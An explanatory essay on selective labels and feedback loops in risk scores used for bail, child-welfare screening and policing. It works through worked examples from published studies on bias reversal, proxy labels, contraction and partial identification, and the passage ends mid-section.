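# Selective labels and performative prediction: what happens when institutions retrain on their own decisions

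## What does an institution fail to learn when it acts on a person?

Many public institutions use statistical models to help decide what to do about a person. These models often produce a risk score, which is an estimate of how likely some event is, based on recorded facts about the case. An American judge deciding whether to release or jail a defendant before trial may see a score for the risk that the defendant will miss the court date. A call worker at a child-welfare agency may see one when deciding whether a report of maltreatment warrants investigation, and a police force may rank streets by the crime it expects there. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use such tools before trial.

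Developers build a risk score from past cases. For each case they need the facts on file at the time (age, charge, earlier arrests) and a label, the recorded outcome they train the model to predict, such as a missed court date. If X is the facts and Y is the label, with Y = 1 when the event happened, the score estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the event among people with those facts. An institution can then follow a threshold policy, acting on a case if and only if its score passes a cutoff, or it can show the score to an official who can disagree with it. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, does the latter. Since 2016, its call workers have seen a score alongside other information when deciding whether to screen in a report (open an investigation) (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

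A defendant who is in jail cannot miss a court date, so the court has labels only for the people it released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave this situation its present name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are selective when an institution records them only for cases that received a particular decision. The pattern is also common outside the courts. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, student placement, credit, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

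### Who has no outcome

Which people lack an outcome depends on what the institution does with a high score.

| Setting | Decision | Recorded outcome | Who has no outcome | Errors that leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Release or jail before trial | Missed court date or new arrest | Jailed defendants (high scores) | False alarms: people in jail who would have come back to court |
| Child-welfare screening | Investigate the report or dismiss it | Court-ordered removal of the child within two years | Families without an investigation (low scores) | Misses: children in danger whom nobody visited |
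| Patrol | Send officers to a street or not | Crimes on the police record | Streets without a patrol (low scores), except for crimes that residents report | Misses: crimes that nobody found or reported |

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) has two terms that explain why the rows differ. Bail is a "selective opportunity" because the court, like a bank making a loan, grants something to people who look safe and then observes how they turn out. Child-welfare screening and patrol are "selective interventions", in which the agency steps in where the risk looks high.

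Suppose a bail model gives a high risk score to a defendant who would have appeared in court. The judge jails him, so he has no chance to show that the score was wrong. When a defendant with a low score absconds, however, the court has a record of the model's mistake. Each new batch of data therefore includes the model's misses but none of its false alarms.

A screening model's misses disappear from the data. When a family with a high score has no serious problem, it gets a visit, no removal follows, and the developers can count a false alarm. But when a child in danger has a low score, no one visits, and the county's records for that child may look just like those of a safe one.

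The same asymmetry limits which reforms an institution can check against its past cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company as a graduate student. Repayment records showed who had been right when the model would have refused a loan that an officer approved, but there were no such records when the model would have approved a loan that an officer refused. A court's old cases can likewise help it assess a proposal to jail more people, but they provide little evidence about a proposal to jail fewer. A child-welfare agency's old cases cannot test a proposal to investigate more families.

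The table simplifies practice in two ways. First, judges release some high-scoring defendants, and some judges release many more than others. Contraction, the testing method that Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced, depends on those differences between judges. Second, as Liu and colleagues point out, a judge often sets a bail amount, and a defendant who cannot raise it may stay in jail. The group without outcomes therefore partly reflects who is poor, whatever the judge thought of the risk.

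A database can also record a missing outcome as a zero. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as Y = Z × Y\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if the decision revealed it and 0 if not. When Z is 0, the recorded label is 0 whatever the true outcome. A court can tell which of its zeros are missing outcomes because it knows whom it jailed. But on a crime map, a street that nobody patrolled and a street where nothing happened can both show zero incidents.

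### A thousand identical files

A hypothetical court shows how large the error can be. It has 1,000 defendants whose records are identical, including their age, charge and history. A model that sees only these records must give every defendant the same score. The judge has also watched each defendant in the courtroom and heard who has somewhere to live. Facts like these, which the human decision-maker saw but the model's data leave out, are called unobservables.

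She releases 600 of the 1,000, and 60 of them fail to appear. She jails the other 400, of whom 160 would have failed to appear if she had released them. The court records 60 failures among the 600 released, or 10%. The true rate for defendants with this file is 220 in 1,000, or 22%.

A model trained on these records will give a score of 10%, which is correct for the defendants whom this judge would have released. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, such a model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the human made the decision that reveals the outcome, in this case release. Its users want P(Y = 1 | X), the failure rate among all defendants with this file. If the court treats the 10% as that rate and releases them all, it will expect 100 failures in the next 1,000 cases and get 220.

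The usual checks don't detect this error. Developers commonly hold back some labeled cases and compare the model's predictions with what happened in them. Those cases are also released defendants, so the predicted and observed rates are both 10% and the model looks perfectly calibrated. Ten times as many defendants would give the same wrong figure with a narrower margin of error. The records are misleading because the judge was able to tell which defendants were more likely to fail. If she had jailed 400 people by lottery, the jailed and the released would have failed at about the same rate, and the records would have been right.

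Statisticians typically correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting each person in it to represent similar people outside it. Since 600 of the 1,000 defendants were released, each released defendant would count as 1,000/600, or about 1.67 people. The 60 failures then become 100 out of 1,000, so the estimated failure rate is still 10%. Reweighting works only if release was as good as random among people with the same file. That condition fails when unobservables affect both release and the outcome.

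The repair also requires overlap, which means that every kind of case must have some chance of receiving the decision that reveals its outcome. The invented court meets this condition, since a defendant with this file has a 60% chance of release, but real courts often do not. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder or for allegedly violating a domestic-violence protective order may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges release nobody of a certain kind, the weight is one divided by zero, and there are no released defendants to represent those who were detained. The software will still produce a score for such people by extrapolating from defendants who are unlike them.

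De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that we should expect such gaps under selective labels, even when there are no unobservables, because the people who do the selecting are trying to predict the same event that the model should predict. So the cases that humans find easiest to call dangerous never get a label. That seems right for bail, and it is a reason for caution about methods that worked on milder kinds of missing data.

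People in older fields encountered this problem long ago and gave it other names. Lenders use the term reject inference for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. In medicine, verification bias arises when only patients with a suspicious first test get the definitive one, so nobody learns how many cases the first test missed. Economists know the problem as sample selection, from James Heckman's work in the 1970s. The textbook example is a survey that has wages only for people with jobs.

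### Missing, produced and changed outcomes

In the examples so far, there is a definite answer to whether each jailed defendant would have appeared in court, but the court doesn't know it. We can call this a missing outcome. People often use "biased data" to describe this and two other distortions, which have different causes and need different remedies.

An institution can itself produce the outcomes it records. This can happen when developers use a proxy label, a recorded event that stands in for the thing they care about. Arrest is a common proxy for crime, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may be a poor one because of reporting practices and overpolicing. Suppose two neighborhoods have 100 offenses each, and police make 30 arrests in the one they patrol heavily and 10 in the other. A model that predicts arrests will rate the first neighborhood three times as risky. No label is missing,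 since every arrest is on file, but the number of arrests depends on policing as well as on offenses.

The Allegheny label is similar. A judge orders each removal, so the label records an official response to a family as well as what went on in the home. The developers, Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2018), acknowledge a related danger in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, which is that relying on government records could disadvantage poor communities and some racial and ethnic groups. They also note, fairly, that the human judgments these tools would supplement or replace are themselves biased, but that does not make the label any better.

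An institution's action can also change the outcome it is trying to predict. Liu and colleagues borrow a parable from the economics literature in which someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what the drug will do. Child-welfare work looks more like the doctor's decision. If an investigation leads to help that keeps a family together, the data record no removal, and a model that ignores the help will treat similar families as low-risk. Guerdan and colleagues report earlier findings that models ignoring an intervention's effect underestimate the risk of the high-risk people who would respond to it best. An action can also make a bad outcome more likely. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023)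 gives the example of a lender that makes a risky borrower more likely to default by charging a higher interest rate.

The "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues credit to the Allegheny developers, helps separate the distortions by considering which problems would remain if a model predicted the recorded label perfectly. If the model could also fill in every missing outcome, the gaps in the data would disappear, and the invented court's figure would be 22%. But a perfect model of arrests would still be predicting police activity along with crime. And perfect predictions of which families would lose a child under present practice would not be enough for the agency to work out which of them an investigation would help.

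All of these problems can occur in a single case. When a call worker dismisses a report, the agency doesn't learn whether screening it in would have led to a removal. If she had screened it in, the agency and the court would have helped produce any removal, and the investigation might have changed how the family fared.

Most institutions retrain their models, fitting them again on data gathered while the previous version was in use. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the technical name for this, repeated risk minimization. Retraining can create a feedback loop, in which a model's output shapes the data its next version learns from. Pagan and colleagues distinguish loops in which the decision controls which cases enter the next training set from loops in which it changes the outcome before anyone records it. Much of the theory concerns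 whether such a loop ever reaches a performatively stable model, one that would not change if retrained on the data it produces.

Retraining corrects some errors but not others. Suppose the invented court releases everyone with the common file because their score is 10%. Within a year it will have recorded 220 failures per 1,000, and the next version of the model will give a score near 22%. Suppose another group has a true failure rate of 15%, but the model estimates it at 50%, and the court jails everyone with a score above 30%. The court releases nobody in that group, so it gets no new labels for them, and the next version has no evidence with which to correct the 50%.

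## Do visible outcomes overstate or understate risk?

People often sum up the danger of training on past decisions as "bias in, bias out", meaning that if officials treated a group unfairly, a model trained on their records will do the same. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) makes this claim about both biased data and biased samples. Its example is a British medical school that, in the 1980s, used earlier admission files to build a program for sorting applicants. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the selectors had.

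That program used the selectors' decisions as its labels, so it predicted what they would have decided. Courts and police forces usually want to predict an event instead, such as a missed court date or a hidden weapon, and the bias can then run in the opposite direction.

### When harsher searches make a group look safer

Police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, model an officer who searches when

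P(Y = 1 | X, U, R) ≥ c − τR.

Here Y = 1 means the person is carrying contraband, X is the recorded facts, and U is the unobservables, such as how the person behaved. R is 1 for members of a group the officer is biased against and 0 for everyone else. The cost of a search is c, and τ is the size of the bias. The larger τ is, the less suspicion the officer needs to search someone in that group.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 pedestrians with identical recorded facts. In each group, 100 people behave very suspiciously, and 40% of them carry contraband. Another 400 behave slightly suspiciously (10% carry), and 500 give no cause for suspicion (2% carry). Each group therefore has 90 carriers, a true rate of 9%. The police search only the very suspicious people in A, but they search both the very suspicious and the slightly suspicious in B. They find contraband in 40 of 100 searches in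 A and 80 of 500 searches in B.

A model trained on the searched people will give A a score of 40% and B a score of 16%. If the force then searches everyone with a score above 20%, it will search all of A and nobody in B.

Both scores are too high, because police search people who look risky. The invented bail court understated risk, because judges release people who look safe. Prejudice against B makes its score less overstated, because police also search less suspicious people in B and so add them to the data. If the police had searched everyone in B, its score would have been exactly right.

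Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Their proof writes the find rate among searched people as the group's true rate plus the average extra suspicion, from unobservables, of those who cleared the bar. Lowering the bar can only lower that average. The result needs three conditions:

- The labels are selective.
- The decision-maker discriminates by applying a different bar to one group, which economists call taste-based discrimination.
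- The decision-maker uses unobservables. If officers had seen only the recorded facts in the example, they could not have picked out the suspicious people, and about 9% of searches would have succeeded in both groups.

The theorem compares a group's score under harsher and milder policing. It doesn't imply that the group will score lower than other groups, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether the resulting model is fair.

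Bias reversal also occurs when discrimination produces fewer labels. A manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants hires only the strongest of them, so a model trained on employees' performance will be more favorable to later Black applicants. Similarly, a judge who is harsh on one group releases only its safest members, so a bail model will understate that group's risk. Random error in the officials' judgments doesn't overturn this result if the error meets a technical condition, but stereotypes or noisier judgments about one group might. Removing race from the model's inputs can also change the direction of the bias, unless the other inputs reveal race completely.

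### The same searches under a different label

Developers could instead train on all 2,000 pedestrians and count everyone the police did not search as having no contraband. Rambachan and Roth note that this is common in certain medical applications. The label then records whether police found contraband, which requires both contraband and a search. In the example, this reverses the ranking.

| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
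|---|---|---|
| Contraband, if everyone's outcome were known | 9% | 9% |
| Contraband, trained on searched people only | 40% | 16% |
| Discovery, trained on everyone | 4% | 8% |
| A search, trained on everyone | 10% | 50% |

B now looks twice as risky as A because the police searched more there. Predicting the search itself, as the medical school in effect did with admissions, widens the gap further. Rambachan and Roth prove that under both labels, a group's score never falls as the bias against it grows.

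Rambachan and Roth tried all three labels on records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk program, which cover over 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. The models were given age, gender, build, race, time and place, but not the officer's stated reason for the stop, which stood in for information that officers have and models lack. Rambachan and Roth used all of these facts, including the stated reason, to estimate each searched person's risk. They then treated people below a cutoff as if they had not been searched, and set a different cutoff for each of the two races. They always kept half of the searches, but varied the cutoffs to raise African Americans' share of them from 80% to 95%. As that share rose, the model trained on searched people placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the models that predicted searches and discoveries placed more of them there.

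This is good evidence that the effect holds in realistic data, but weak evidence about the actual New York police, because Rambachan and Roth created the extra bias themselves, using the kind of cutoff that their theory assumes.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using records from the same program. They trained a model to predict weapon possession and set its cutoffs so that it targeted 11% of the innocent people in every racial group in the stop data. When they reweighted the records to resemble the city's population, the model still targeted 11% of innocent white people, but it targeted 14% to 20% of innocent people in the other groups. The police had stopped a different mix of people from each group, so cutoffs that were fair among those stopped were unfair across the city.

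The two findings are compatible. Kallus and Zhou assume that selection depends on recorded facts, chiefly precinct and race, and they count errors across a whole population. Rambachan and Roth ask how the scores of people with the same recorded facts change when officers also use information missing from the data. Biased searches could lower every Black pedestrian's score, and the model could still target more innocent Black people than innocent white people.

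In practice, the size of the reversal depends on how much weaker the grounds for the extra searches are. In 2024, according to the California Attorney General's *California Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board Releases Report*, 20% of searches based only on consent found contraband, compared with 26% of searches in which officers had no discretion. The California Policy Lab's *Racial Disparities in Searches During Police Stops* puts the 2023 discovery rate at 27% overall and 30% for white people, the highest of any group. These gaps are much smaller than the one in the invented example, and they vary. PPIC's *Have Racial Disparities in Law Enforcement Stops Narrowed?* reports that searches of Black people generally yield less contraband, but that searches during police department stops were an exception in 2023.

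### When help makes a family look safe

Selection is only one source of error, since an agency's own help can also make a high-risk family look safe.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, distinguish two risks that a score might estimate. Let T = 1 if the agency screens a report in and T = 0 if it doesn't. Let Y⁰ be the outcome without an investigation and Y¹ the outcome with one. A standard model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the risk under the agency's past mix of decisions. A call worker deciding whether a family needs a visit wants to know P(Y⁰ = 1 | X), the risk if nobody investigates.

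If recorded facts explain the agency's choices, and π(X) is the share of such families that it investigated, then

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | X) − π(X) × [P(Y⁰ = 1 | X) − P(Y¹ = 1 | X)].

The standard score therefore understates the risk without an investigation by the share of families investigated times the reduction in risk from investigating. Suppose the agency receives 1,000 reports about each of two kinds of family, and the outcome is another report within six months. Without an investigation, half of the first kind would have another report. The agency investigates 800 of them and cuts their rate to 10%, so the records show 80 new reports from the investigated families and 100 from the other 200, or 18% overall. The second kind has a 25% risk without an investigation. The agency investigates only 100 of these families and cuts their rate to 5%, so the records show 5 new reports from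 the investigated families and 225 from the other 900, or 23% overall. A standard model will rank the first kind as safer, although its risk without an investigation is twice as high, and an agency that followed the model would stop investigating the families it had helped most.

Coston and colleagues' remedy is to train only on cases without an investigation:

P(Y⁰ = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, T = 0).

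In the example, this gives the correct 50% and 25%. The equation relies on three assumptions: investigating one family doesn't affect another's outcome, every family has some chance of not being investigated (overlap), and no unobserved factor influences both the decision and the outcome.

The usual accuracy check can favor the wrong model because it compares predictions with outcomes that the agency's help has already changed. Coston and colleagues showed this on synthetic data, where they knew both potential outcomes for every case. The recorded rate of bad outcomes was 17%, but the rate without treatment was 40%. The standard model scored better on the usual check although it was worse at predicting Y⁰, the outcome without treatment. They therefore used a "doubly robust" check. It starts with a predicted Y⁰ for every case, then corrects the average using the prediction errors on untreated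 cases, each weighted by 1/(1 − π(X)), where π(X) is the estimated probability of treatment. The estimate is sound if either the outcome predictions or the treatment probabilities are right.

They then trained both kinds of model on more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline to predict whether a new report would follow within six months. They could not use removal as the label because it is selective. The standard model again did better on the usual check, but the alternative did better on the doubly robust check, which also indicated that the standard model underestimated risk for both Black and white families.

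Nobody can observe Y⁰ for an investigated family, so Coston and colleagues also compared the scores with social workers' later decisions. If the county screened in only the riskiest half of calls, it would screen out nearly 50% of the cases in which workers later placed the child outside the home if it used the standard model, and 27% if it used the alternative. The standard model gave a placed case a higher score than an unplaced one 48% of the time, compared with 62% for the alternative and 50% for random guessing.

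A score of 0.62 is still weak, and agreement with social workers is only as good a test as the social workers' judgment. The assumption about unobservables is also strong. If call workers investigate families that sound worse than their files, the uninvestigated families are safer than investigated families with similar files, and the corrected model will still understate risk. However, Coston and colleagues included the workers' own ratings of risk and danger in the model's inputs, which makes the assumption easier to accept.

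An institution's actions can also make visible outcomes overstate risk. Liu and colleagues repeat a warning about "zombie predictions", which overestimate risk because the training data predate a reform. If jailing people before trial makes them more likely to be arrested later, a model trained on data from a period of heavy detention will overestimate risk under a policy of release.

### When arrest stands for crime

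A proxy label adds its own error, which statisticians call label bias when it is systematic. In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative damaged fairness considerably more than leaving members of the group out of the data.

A model trained on arrests could overstate Black people's relative risk for drug crime and understate it for robbery. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that police catch a larger share of offenders in minority groups for drug and traffic offenses. But in its data on violent crimes known to police in 16 states, arrests followed 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. For robbery, the figures were 36% and 19%. Much of the gap arose because incidents with Black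 offenders were concentrated in places where police made arrests less often. In Memphis, 89% of the recorded offenders in simple assaults were Black, and police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in the Nashville area. Within each place, the arrest rates for the two races were similar.

Developers often respond to poor predictions by adding more inputs, the "kitchen sink" approach. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can make a score worse at predicting crime while making it better at predicting arrest.

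Suppose Ann and Bob each have three past arrests. Police catch 30% of offenses in Ann's neighborhood and 10% in Bob's, so we would estimate about 10 past offenses for Ann and 30 for Bob. If people's offense counts tend to move halfway back toward an average of 20, we would expect 15 offenses from Ann and 25 from Bob over the next period, but 4.5 arrests for Ann and only 2.5 for Bob. A model that uses neighborhood to predict arrests will rate Ann as riskier. A model that uses only past arrests will score them equally, which is closer to the truth.

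Among people who are alike on the other inputs, a feature may be positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that dropping such a feature reduces the average squared error on the true outcome, provided that the prediction is linear in the feature. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, extra inputs generally help.

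Developers can check how an input correlates with arrest, but they rarely have data on how it correlates with crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests from one large county and had to simulate offending. Leaving out neighborhood helped when they assumed that it was negatively related to future crime, given age and past arrests, and hurt when they assumed the relation was sufficiently positive. Their health-care case is firmer because the data, a synthetic version of real patient records, include a measure of illness as well as cost. They compared two models that predicted cost, one with 128 inputs and one that added 22 demographic and past-spending inputs. The extra inputs helped predict cost, but the smaller model found more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients at every program size. In a related result, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric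 Embeddings* (2026) finds that the more a model's inputs reveal group membership, the more of a label's bias it is likely to inherit.

### Which direction to expect

The direction of the error depends on which cases have outcomes, how developers counted the rest, whether the institution's action changed the outcomes, and what event the label records. The entries for searches and bail assume that officials had some skill in using information that the data doesn't record.

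| Mechanism | Score compared with the true risk | Effect on a group's score if the institution acted on it more often |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes known only for people who looked risky (searches) | Too high | Lowers it |
| Outcomes known only for people who looked safe (bail) | Too low | Lowers it |
| Missing outcomes counted as zero | Too low | Raises it |
| The official's decision used as the label | Either | Raises it |
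| The action prevented harm | Too low for people left without help | Lowers it |
| The action caused harm | Too high for people left alone | Raises it |
| Arrest used for crime | Usually too low, most of all where police catch few offenders | Raises it |

Several mechanisms can affect the same score. A bail model trained on new arrests among released defendants will understate a group's risk if judges released only its safest members, while heavy policing of that group pushes its score up. The table gives the direction of each effect, but whether the score ends up too high or too low depends on their sizes.

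## How can a bail algorithm be tested when jailed defendants have no outcome?

A court considering a bail algorithm needs to know what would happen if judges followed it. Its past cases have no outcomes for people whom a judge jailed but the algorithm would have released. Researchers have tried filling in these missing outcomes, designing tests that don't need them, calculating how much they could matter, and running an experiment in which they cancel out.

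### Borrowing outcomes from similar defendants

The simplest method is imputation, which gives jailed defendants the failure rate of released defendants with similar files. It assumes that judges had no useful information beyond those files. In the invented court with 1,000 identical files, imputation would predict 40 failures among the 400 jailed defendants, but 160 would have failed if released.

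In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues relied partly on imputation to study 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on some of these cases to predict failure to appear from facts such as the current charge and past record, and tested it on the others. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so "crime" in the study's New York results means a missed court date unless otherwise specified.

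They then simulated a court that released the defendants with the lowest predicted risk first. If this court released as many people as the judges did, crime would be about 25% lower. If it kept crime at the same level as under the judges, it could jail about 42% fewer people.

Those figures depend on imputed outcomes for every defendant the judges jailed but the algorithm would release. Kleinberg and colleagues report similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about unobserved factors. They also made comparisons that need no imputation.

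### Asking the algorithm only to jail more people

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which starts from the cases of a lenient judge. The algorithm may jail some of the people this judge released, but it may not release anyone the judge jailed. It therefore changes decisions only for defendants whose outcomes the court knows.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, and 135 of them fail to appear. The strict judge releases 700, and 84 fail to appear. To match the strict judge's release rate, the evaluator ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the algorithm's score and marks the riskiest 200 as jailed. According to court records, 70 of those 200 failed to appear, which leaves 65 failures among the remaining 700.

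| Who decides | Released | Jailed | Failures to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 100 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 300 | 84 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm jails 200 more | 700 | 300 | 65 |

At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices result in 19 fewer failures than the strict judge's. Unobserved factors don't bias this count, because it doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done.

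The comparison requires the two judges to receive similar defendants. It also can't test a release rate above 90%, because the lenient judge jailed the other 10%. And the 65 failures reflect both the lenient judge's decisions and the algorithm's, because the 100 defendants that judge jailed stay in jail even if the algorithm would have released them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out a further limit. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, even the most lenient judge's cases can't show how the algorithm would do with such people. They propose using experts' consistent decisions to fill in the missing labels. That is reasonable when the agreement comes from expertise, but if the judges share a mistaken belief, the new labels will repeat it.

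### How New York's judges ranked defendants

Researchers can make these comparisons in New York because the judge who hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. This is called quasi-random assignment because judges aren't assigned by lottery, but the result should resemble one. Kleinberg and colleagues found that, within the same borough, courthouse, day of the week and year, defendants' recorded characteristics appeared unrelated to their judge's leniency.

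The algorithm gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a predicted crime risk of about 63%, yet the judges released nearly half of them. Of those released, 56% failed to appear and about 63% committed other new crimes. This suggests that the judges were not using what they saw in the courtroom to pick out the safe members of this group.

Alternatively, the judges may have known the risk and accepted it because they thought jail was justified only in extreme cases. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by comparing judges who differed in leniency. If all judges rank defendants correctly by risk and differ only in how much risk they accept, the additional defendants a stricter judge jails should be the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release.

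Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into fifths by leniency and found that the stricter judges didn't jail the riskiest defendants first. Judges in the second most lenient fifth jailed more defendants than those in the most lenient fifth. All of these extra jailings could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an additional 13 percentage points of defendants and reduced crime by 18.7%. If they had jailed people starting with those at highest predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 additional points, or reduced crime by 32.9% by jailing the full 13. These results are more reliable than those of the headline simulation because they only involve jailing people whose outcomes are known.

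A separate test suggests why the judges did badly. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, then simulated releasing people in order of that prediction. This "predicted judge" did much better than the real judges, so when real judges departed from their usual pattern, they were apparently responding more to irrelevant details or passing moods than to private information about risk. Jens Ludwig and Mullainathan, two of the researchers, later noted more broadly that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge is inconsistent from day to day.

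If the unrecorded factors that judges act on are mostly noise, bail scores should understate risk only slightly. But the test concerns judges on average, so it doesn't rule out that some judges, or judges in some kinds of case, know something useful.

Judges might also care about things the algorithm ignores, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked the most obvious ones. Their simulated policies reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, even when they trained the algorithm only on failure to appear. Training it on violent crime instead could cut murder, rape and robbery by more than half without jailing more people. The simulated policies could also reduce the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The pattern was similar in data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties across the country, where most states ask judges to consider new crimes as well as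 flight.

### Measuring discrimination by an algorithm that never sees race

A policy can jail fewer Black people than judges do and still treat Black and white defendants unequally. To check for this, an evaluator would ideally compare how often the algorithm recommends release for Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. But nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

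The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull addressed this problem by using the quasi-random assignment of defendants to judges. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see failure rates of 12%, 14% and 16% among the people they release. The failure rate rises by two points for each ten-point increase in the release rate, so a judge who released everyone would see a rate of about 18%, which is an estimate for all defendants, including those whom real judges jailed. An evaluator can make the same extrapolation for each race, and for the people of each race whom the algorithm would release.

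Suppose these estimates imply that, in both racial groups, 800 of every 1,000 defendants would appear in court if released. The algorithm recommends release for 640 of the 800 white defendants who would appear (80%), but only 540 of the 800 Black defendants who would appear (67.5%).

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that a machine-learning algorithm in New York City discriminated against Black defendants, even though its training data left out race and ethnicity. This can happen because other inputs, such as past arrests, differ between racial groups in ways that don't match differences in conduct.

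Their result doesn't contradict the findings on race from Kleinberg and colleagues, who asked whether an algorithm could jail a smaller share of minority defendants than the judges did. An algorithm can do that and still treat Black defendants less favorably than white defendants who would behave the same way.

### When judges differ in skill

Comparisons between judges are much harder to interpret if some judges are better at their job. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) examines this problem for studies that use judges' leniency to estimate a decision's effects. Such studies usually assume monotonicity, which in its strict form means that anyone jailed by one judge would also be jailed by any harsher judge. A weaker version, average monotonicity, requires each person's chance of jail to rise with the judge's overall jailing rate, but allows exceptions for particular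 pairs of judges.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases. For each judge, 800 of the defendants would appear in court if released and 200 would not. The careful judge misjudges 10% of each group, and the careless judge misjudges 30%.

| | Careful judge | Careless judge |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed, but would have appeared | 80 | 240 |
| Jailed, and would have failed | 180 | 140 |
| Total jailed | 260 | 380 |
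| Released and failed to appear | 20 | 60 |

The careless judge looks harsher because most defendants are safe, so careless errors mostly put safe people in jail. But this judge is less likely to jail defendants who would fail to appear, which violates average monotonicity. An economist who attributed the difference in outcomes to the difference in jailing would conclude that 120 extra jailings caused 40 extra failures to appear.

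The extrapolation that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used would also give a wrong answer for these judges. The careful judge releases 74% of defendants, of whom 2.7% fail, and the careless judge releases 62%, of whom 9.7% fail. A straight line through those points, extended to a 100% release rate, gives a negative failure rate, but the true rate is 20%.

Contraction doesn't assume monotonicity, but differences in skill can distort its results too. Here the careful judge is the lenient one, with 740 releases and 20 failures. If an evaluator jailed 120 of those 740 people by lottery to match the careless judge's 620 releases, about 17 failures would remain. An algorithm no better than a lottery would therefore appear to cut the careless judge's 60 failures by more than 70%, even though the difference is due entirely to the careful judge's decisions.

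Evaluators can guard against this by including the lottery as a comparison. In the earlier contraction example, jailing 200 of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by lottery would leave about 105 failures. The algorithm left 65 and the strict judge 84, so the algorithm's ranking did help. Kleinberg and colleagues were aware of the danger and present evidence that the most lenient New York judges had no special ability to screen out bad risks.

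It is hard to say how serious the problem is elsewhere. Mungan proves that average monotonicity fails when judges receive equally informative signals about both kinds of defendant and have no strong presumption in favor of jail or release. It can still hold if differences in judges' presumptions outweigh differences in their skill. Researchers usually can't check whether it holds, because each defendant sees only one judge.

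Appeals and other panels are an exception because several judges vote on the same case. Mungan describes a study of such panels that found possible violations in about 4% to 11% of cases and argued that the resulting bias would be small. The calculation assumed, however, that judges would decide alone the same way they vote in a group. Mungan also warns that even a few violations can reverse the sign of an estimate if jail affects some people very differently from others.

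### Calculating how much the missing outcomes could matter

Another approach, which economists call partial identification, is to report the range of answers consistent with the records. It requires weaker assumptions than imputation, but the range may be too wide to support a conclusion.

Suppose the algorithm in the contraction example, acting on its own, would jail 300 of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants: 60 whom the judge jailed and 240 whom the judge released. It would release the other 660 people whom the judge released, 55 of whom failed to appear, and 40 people whom the judge jailed, who have no outcomes. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 55 failures, if none of those 40 would have failed to appear, to 95, if all of them would have. The strict judge had 84, so the records can't establish whether the algorithm or the strict judge is better.

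More records of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an extreme example in which only a quarter of outcomes are visible, half good and half bad. A model that always predicts a good outcome has the same error rate in these records as one that always predicts a bad outcome. Either could be far better in the whole population, depending on the hidden three quarters.

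Evaluators can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much hidden cases differ from visible ones. Mansouri uses a number, Γ (gamma), to cap the ratio of the odds of the outcome in hidden cases to the odds in visible cases with the same recorded facts. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. When Γ = 1, hidden and visible cases with the same facts have the same risk, which is the assumption behind imputation.

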